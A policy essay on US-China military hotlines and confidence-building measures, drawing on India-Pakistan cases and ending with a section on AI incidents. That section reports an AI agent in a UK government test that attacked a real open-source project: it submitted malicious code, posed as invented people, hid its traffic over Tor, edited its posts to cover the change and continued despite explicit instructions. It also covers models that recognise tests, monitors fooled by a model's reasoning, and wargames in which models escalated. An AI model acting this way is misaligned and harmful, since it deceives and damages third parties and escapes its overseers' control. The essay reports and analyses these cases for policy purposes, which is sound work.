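When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call and China refused. The Americans had understood that both sides set up their telephone link for this type of event. *Austin seeks meeting with China, says 'right time to talk is now'* (Yeo, 2023) reports that Austin publicly pressed for talks that June at the annual defence conference in Singapore. He had a brief exchange with China's defence minister at a dinner, according to the Express Tribune. The minister was under American sanctions, which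 Beijing wanted lifted before talks.

One call on the Defense Telephone Link served its purpose in the autumn of 2020, when Milley told his Chinese counterpart that Donald Trump would not manufacture a crisis with China before the election. Freeman and McFarland add that the Pentagon had learned of China's fears partly through "Track 2" talks, which are unofficial meetings of scholars and retired officials. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, by contrast, Chinese leaders were angry rather than afraid.

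### The count of risky intercepts

Fighter pilots routinely fly up to foreign military aircraft to identify them, which is called an intercept. The Pentagon counts the Chinese intercepts it considers "coercive and risky", such as those in which the pilot flies within a few metres, releases flares or cuts across the other aircraft's nose. It counted more than 180 against American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade, and nearly 300 when allied aircraft are included.

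Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025) describes two encounters from the spring and early summer of 2023. The American military accused a Chinese pilot of a needlessly aggressive manoeuvre, and days later a Chinese destroyer sailed across the path of an American one. Beijing blamed the Americans for "provoking risk" by sending ships so close to its shores.

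In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to resume high-level military communication. The maritime meetings restarted in April 2024, and Austin spoke with China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, the same month. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes that call as one of many such contacts at the time. In December 2024 the Pentagon reported that risky intercepts had become less frequent since late 2023, but apparently gave no new total.

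The 2015 rules for encounters between aircraft can't by themselves explain the fall in bad intercepts, since they applied both during the two bad years and after them. As with the ceasefire on the Line of Control, behaviour changed a lot while the text stayed the same. The talks may not have caused the fall either, because a Chinese leader who wanted calmer relations could have told his pilots to keep their distance and his officials to reopen the talks in the same week. The meetings may still have helped to keep bad intercepts down, because officers can show each other video of one and complain about it in private.

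The Pentagon's count of intercepts has the same weakness as India's count of Chinese incursions. It records how Chinese pilots behave when they meet American aircraft, but China objects to the aircraft being there at all, which an intercept count cannot measure.

### Why Beijing does not pick up

Part of the explanation is the chain of command, because Chinese officers need approval from above before they speak to a foreign military in a crisis. A fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute told Semafor that this would limit even a second, direct line between the US Indo-Pacific Command and China's Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan.

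Chinese officials also prefer "crisis prevention" to crisis management, according to a commentary in China-US Focus. The United States expects ships and aircraft from the two sides to meet and wants a line of communication open when they do. China wants American forces to stay farther from its coast, which is why it makes the seat-belt objection. American officials reply that sailing through the Taiwan Strait is legal and that they will keep doing it.

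Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal, whereas China is weaker than the United States and so cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate and a high level of secrecy ahead of reassurance. Freeman and McFarland, who cite both, contrast these views with Thomas Schelling's account of two superpowers that each feared a surprise attack from the other.

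If Hu is right, China should become more willing to talk as its forces catch up. In November 2026 a journalist asked China's defence ministry about an Australian think tank's finding that the gap between the US and Chinese militaries was the narrowest on record. The spokesman, Chen Xi, replied that China does not take part in arms races, according to China Military Online's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). Contacts have grown during 2026, but Trump and Xi have also been meeting every few months, so it is hard to tell whether the narrower gap or their meetings caused the increase.

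These explanations are incomplete, because Chinese officers do answer some calls. In September 2020 they answered when the Indian army asked about five missing men, although the same hierarchy was in place on that frontier. But the question was small, the answer committed nobody in Beijing to anything, and the safety of China's own troops there depended on the Indian troops facing them.

### A suspended channel as a message

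Military contacts between the United States and China partly follow the South Asian pattern, in that calls are least likely to work in the first hours of a crisis and routine meetings resume afterwards. But India and Pakistan have mostly kept the DGMO hotline open during their disputes. Pakistan's general rejected India's message on 7 May 2025, yet three days later the two armies used the same line to stop the war. India punished Pakistan that spring by suspending the Indus Waters Treaty, whereas China often cancels military talks to punish the United States.

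The difference probably comes from what each side loses by cutting contact. Indian and Pakistani soldiers face each other every day along hundreds of kilometres, so a general who cut the hotline might need it the next day to retrieve a body or stop a mortar duel. American and Chinese forces meet when American ships and aircraft come to the western Pacific, where China does not want them. The Americans have usually been the ones asking to talk, so China loses little by refusing and annoys the United States a good deal. The Carnegie Endowment noted that in August 2021 China had resumed talks on trade and climate but still seemed reluctant to reopen crisis channels, which the Americans wanted most.

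Lower-level military meetings have sometimes continued when senior ones were called off. In November 2024 China's defense minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin at a conference in Laos, after new American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024) called it the first breakdown in military talks in a year. The two countries' navies still held their annual maritime safety meeting that month.

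Freeman and McFarland point to the 1950s, when American and Chinese diplomats held regular talks even though neither government recognised the other and Dwight Eisenhower had, by some counts, threatened China with nuclear weapons eight times. The talks may have been little better than organised shouting, but they reportedly lowered the risk of war at several decisive moments. Freeman and McFarland would like similar low-profile meetings now. A government gains little by cancelling a meeting that the public has never heard of. They would also like more Track 2 groups, such as one for retired generals and admirals, and they regret that Washington has closed or weakened some of the institutes that used to organise such contacts, including the one where both of them worked.

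### The memorandum that nobody has signed

Military contacts declined again when Trump returned to office in January 2025. On 31 October his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dong in Malaysia. In early November Hegseth announced that they would set up channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise", according to The Watch. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual and expected little from it.

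In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said that communication was "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, 2026). He was speaking at a Chinese embassy party for the Chinese army's anniversary, where criticism would have been out of place. In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

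The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the American account, reports that officials discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The Chinese account, in Global Times (2026), focuses on carrying out what the two presidents had agreed and on avoiding misjudgement. Neither account mentions the memorandum. The Americans describe the group as annual, but the Chinese counted this as its fourth meeting, and yearly meetings since 2020 would have made it the seventh.

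The maritime officers have met more regularly. They met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed the year's compliance with the rules for encounters, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) adds that the head of the Eastern Theatre Command led a Chinese delegation that met American representatives at a conference in Canada earlier in the year. Talks between regional commanders were among those China cancelled in 2022.

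The memorandum had still not appeared by early December. On 15 November the Russian magazine Profil, summarising a South China Morning Post report, wrote that negotiators hoped to finish before the summit in Shenzhen on the 19th but that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing them. If that is accurate, the delay this time came from Washington. Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms at the summit, but no signing followed. A week later, when a journalist asked whether Hegseth would be welcome in China, Chen Xi spoke of regular dialogue between the militaries but did not say yes.

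At the same press conference, another journalist asked about reports that more than 100 Chinese navy and coast guard ships had been active in the western Pacific. An American think tank had called this a large unannounced exercise that rehearsed isolating Taiwan before local elections there. Chen called the training legitimate and objected to the fuss over it. China could have told the Pentagon beforehand under the 2014 memorandum, which is voluntary, but neither government has disclosed whether China did.

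A new memorandum could shorten the 48 hours, or let a duty officer confirm that a message has arrived. It would help more if both sides promised to leave the line and the maritime meetings out of any retaliation, but nothing published about the draft suggests that it includes such a promise. At the embassy party in July, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, listed four red lines for Washington, starting with Taiwan. Disputes over Taiwan have led to most of the suspensions since 2008.

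## What AI changes

When a Chinese crew took the American underwater drone in 2016, both governments knew which ship had done it and where, though they could still argue about whether China had any right to the drone. An incident involving an AI agent may leave even those facts unclear, as a British test showed in July 2026.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. In each run, a model had to find its way through a simulated network. AISI left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

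AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, tried to reach its goal through a real open-source project on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It proposed a change that contained malicious code, then posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It hid its traffic with the anonymity network Tor. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and some of those agents later used the accounts it had created.

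The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 made nine of those 10 runs, out of 43 it attempted, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

To the maintainer, this looked like the work of several patient people. In 2024 an unknown attacker used much the same method to plant a back door in XZ Utils, a tool that runs on many of the world's servers, and many security specialists suspected a state was responsible. If the GitHub project had belonged to a Chinese state company, British officials would have told Beijing, truthfully, that a test had gone wrong. A spy agency caught attacking the project would have given the same explanation.

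It is also unclear in what sense the attack was an accident. Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" who were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. They took the summary of its work that the model was relying on just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet.

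Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were usually enough for it to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would do harm.

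The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022 had no purpose of its own, so "accident" described it well enough. In this case no person wanted the attack, but the agent planned it over many steps. The 1988 pact between India and Pakistan forbids actions "aimed at causing" damage to nuclear sites. It is hard to say whether an attack like this one on a power station would break such a rule, because the software picked the target and the British had not aimed at anything.

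This makes a reassuring telephone call worth even less than it was at Kargil or during Brasstacks, and checkable detail worth more. AISI published its account a week after discovering the attack, by which time it had told GitHub and helped it remove what the agent had left behind. India was far less open about its missile in 2022, but the British were not dealing with a rival that might respond to an admission by firing a missile.

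### Who finds out first

AISI's security staff noticed the attack on the morning of 28 July, when they saw data leaving through Tor. The agents had been acting on the live internet since the 25th. The staff stopped every run within an hour of noticing the attack.

AI companies have sometimes taken far longer to notice. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its own model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI staff failed to notice for weeks that a group of models had strayed from a set of test questions,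 according to a Washington Post report listed in the AI Incident Database.

The record of notification measures applies only partly to AI. India and Pakistan could promise to report nuclear accidents "immediately" because their own forces held the weapons, and an army that launches a missile by mistake knows that it has launched one. The United States and China can promise to pass on what companies tell them, but a company can report only what it has looked for. If the United States had promised in January to report AI break-ins immediately, it would have been in breach for seven months without anyone in Washington or at Anthropic knowing.

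A State Department diplomat who relays a company's first guess about a runaway agent could mislead Beijing without meaning to, as Nawaz Sharif seems to have misled India over Kargil. The diplomat would probably have less power than a prime minister to find out the truth.

Governments would also have to choose which of many incidents to report. Huxiu cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 1,664 cases of AI systems getting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July. Huxiu also cites a Stanford University report that found only 362 AI safety incidents in all of 2025, so the two counts must be measuring different things. If American and Chinese officials reported everything on the longer list, they would send about ten notices a day at July's rate, and an important one would be easy to miss.

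### Minutes and months

Much writing on AI and war is about speed. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other so fast that a conflict escalates before anyone decides that it should. The phrase echoes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices sharply down and back up in about half an hour.

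The South Asian cases mostly ran more slowly. Pakistan's radar operators had only minutes to judge the stray Indian missile, but nobody had to decide on retaliation in that time. The generals had hours to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025.

A hypothetical exchange shows what AI could change. An American cloud company and a Chinese bank each have an AI agent guarding their networks. At 3:00 a faulty update makes the American agent probe the bank's servers for weaknesses. The bank's agent classifies this as an attack and blocks every address the cloud company owns, which also cuts off several hundred Chinese factories that order parts through the company. The American agent takes the sudden loss of Chinese traffic as a sign of sabotage and disconnects the company's remaining Chinese customers. By 3:04 hospitals in two provinces have lost their booking systems. Neither agent has broken into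 anything, and each has followed a defensible rule.

Two AI agents could escalate a conflict before a duty officer had time to answer the telephone. A hotline could not prevent that escalation, but it could still help to end it, because the two operators could agree to switch both agents off. Limiting the escalation as it happens would require a rule that the agents already follow, such as a ban on cutting off any address except the one that sent a probe. Indian and Chinese soldiers at Galwan had no time to ask for orders either, and the ban on firing held because they already knew it. American stock exchanges drew a similar lesson from the flash crash and now halt trading automatically when prices fall too far.

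The known AI incidents, however, have unfolded slowly, and nobody was rushed into a decision. The agent in the British test worked for three days, and the January break-in went unnoticed until August. The delay caused a different problem, because by the time anyone could write a notice, the victims might have spent months blaming somebody else.

### What outsiders can count

An Indian lookout can count Chinese tanks by a lake, and a satellite can count them again the following week. Researchers can also test an AI model, but they learn less from the result than they would from a count of tanks.

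Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
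| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, attempted an attack about one two-hundredth as often. A company can replace one with the other overnight, and a foreign government would see only a new version number on a website. The same would be true if a company replaced a safe version with a dangerous one.

The low figures may also make the newer models look better behaved than they are. In only 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its conduct, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. The result for GPT-6 Astra may instead make it look worse than it is, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might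 act differently on the real internet. Armies can hide tanks from a satellite, but this doesn't change how many they have, whereas a model that recognises a test may change the behaviour being measured.

A promise to keep one's models below some level of dangerous behaviour would therefore resemble the troop ceilings for which India and China never agreed on numbers. It would also be harder to measure, because a model's behaviour may change while it is being tested. This strengthens the earlier finding that a limit must apply to something the other side can observe, such as an entry into a named computer system.

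Location may be less of an obstacle than it first seems. No one disputes who owns the computers of a port in Ningbo or a hospital in Ohio, so a rule against entering them needs no map, unlike the distance rules between India and China. Places that are open to everyone are harder to cover. Mythos 5 submitted a change to the GitHub project, as anyone may do, so the wrong lay in what the change contained and not in how it gained access.

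An agent can also involve several countries. In the July case, a British agency was testing an American model on an American platform. The channel that Scott Bessent described in November covers incidents involving each government's own models, so Washington would have had to report an attack that began in a British laboratory without any involvement by American officials.

### Machines and people in simulated crises

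No crisis has yet tested these measures with AI, so some researchers have simulated one. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, a wargame run for the American research organisation RAND. Players acted as governments in a fictional conflict in East Asia and could decide how much their autonomous systems did without approval. They gave the systems more autonomy to show resolve, and the systems' speed led to escalation that no player had intended. The game illustrates how a flash war might start. But it was a single game, with machines that its designers had to imagine, and Wong and colleagues called for more games with other scenarios.

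By 2024 researchers could run crisis simulations with real language models as the players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. They ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three opening situations, one of them entirely peaceful, and scored the actions from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for nuclear use.

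None of the models de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the 14 days, and all built up their armed forces. GPT-3.5 escalated most, with its average score rising from about 10 to 26 even from the peaceful start. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." These models are several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept, so its numbers are now only of historical interest. But the gap between GPT-4 with and without safety training is still a useful warning about altered copies of models.

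*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) tested newer models in a simulation that included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. The program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident. India was in the same position when it fired its missile by mistake.

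Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and some models treated them as an opportunity. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because the program raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games and won none of them, but it won six of its eight games with a fixed end, where it escalated sharply as time ran out.

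In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions available, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender. South Asian leaders have behaved differently. Sharif withdrew Pakistani forces from the heights above Kargil, and India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days in May 2025.

Part of the difference comes from the rules of the simulation. In Payne's game, the side that took the more violent action each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game, so conceding was bad play. Real leaders gain nothing so definite by escalating, and they risk being killed. The models were also trained on text that includes decades of Cold War strategy, so their arguments for exploiting an accident may repeat that text. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the deadlines were tied to particular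 scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

According to Payne's summary, a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive. Simulations with language models are therefore poor evidence about what Xi Jinping or an Indian prime minister would do. The fifty years of actual crises are much better evidence, though there have been few of them.

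AI could affect a crisis through the advice it gives officers, who already use such software. An analyst's chatbot nearly led American troops to board a Chinese cargo ship, but the mistake was caught because someone reread the report. If a model that drafts options for a general tends to leave out the conciliatory ones, or to urge action as a deadline approaches, the general may never learn that the advice is skewed. If two commanders have each relied on such advice, a hotline call between them might just pass on its errors.

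### What software could make easier

Some features of AI should make confidence-building measures easier to run, most of all the record that an agent leaves. Nobody outside India's government and air force knows exactly what the crew did before the 2022 launch, but AISI could read every step that its agents had taken in 122 runs. It and Anthropic then agreed that a few researchers on each side could study the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with the sensitive parts removed. Two rival governments could copy that arrangement. This would address companies' fear of giving away how their models work, which is one reason they stay silent.

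The record is easy to edit, and it can also mislead an honest reader because part of it is the model's own explanation of its actions. Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the GitHub project and concluded that the maintainer must be software, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's automated monitor would probably have missed a similar attack during one of the company's own tests, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. The addresses, times and commands in a log therefore deserve more trust than the model's explanations.

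Translation is a smaller gain, because a shortage of interpreters did not cause the silences of 1999, 2001 and 2023. Indian and Pakistani generals can talk to each other in English or in a shared vernacular, but American and Chinese officers need interpreters. Software can now translate a technical notice between English and Chinese in seconds, and a second program can check the translation.

Shared testing could do more. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that the two governments plan to exchange good practice in evaluating advanced models. Some testing needs no agreement. In 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they could do because its developer had released the weights. They found it less capable than the best closed American models, according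 to a notice from AISI. Chinese officials cannot run the same tests on the strongest American models, whose weights are secret. An exchange of results would give Beijing information it lacks, which may be why Beijing would value one and why American officials may hesitate. Test results also have weaknesses, as the newer Anthropic models show.

### How far the comparison carries

The South Asian lessons about people apply best to AI crises, because people will still decide whether to answer a call. The AI evidence gives no reason to expect an angry leader to take a call about a damaged port more readily than one about a bombed embassy.

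The lessons about notices and limits apply less well to AI. A notice depends on someone knowing what happened, and a limit depends on someone being able to see whether it is kept. Indian and Pakistani officers could assume they knew what their own forces had done, but negotiators on AI can't assume the same about AI systems.

In one respect, the AI channel could be more like the Indian and Pakistani generals' hotline, which both sides need, than like the American and Chinese defence link, on which Washington has done most of the asking. AI agents cross the border in both directions. Huxiu reports that Chinese models now handle about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models. As more of the world's software runs on Chinese models, some of the agents that go wrong in American hospitals and ports will be Chinese,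 and officials in Beijing will sometimes need Washington to believe that nobody sent them.
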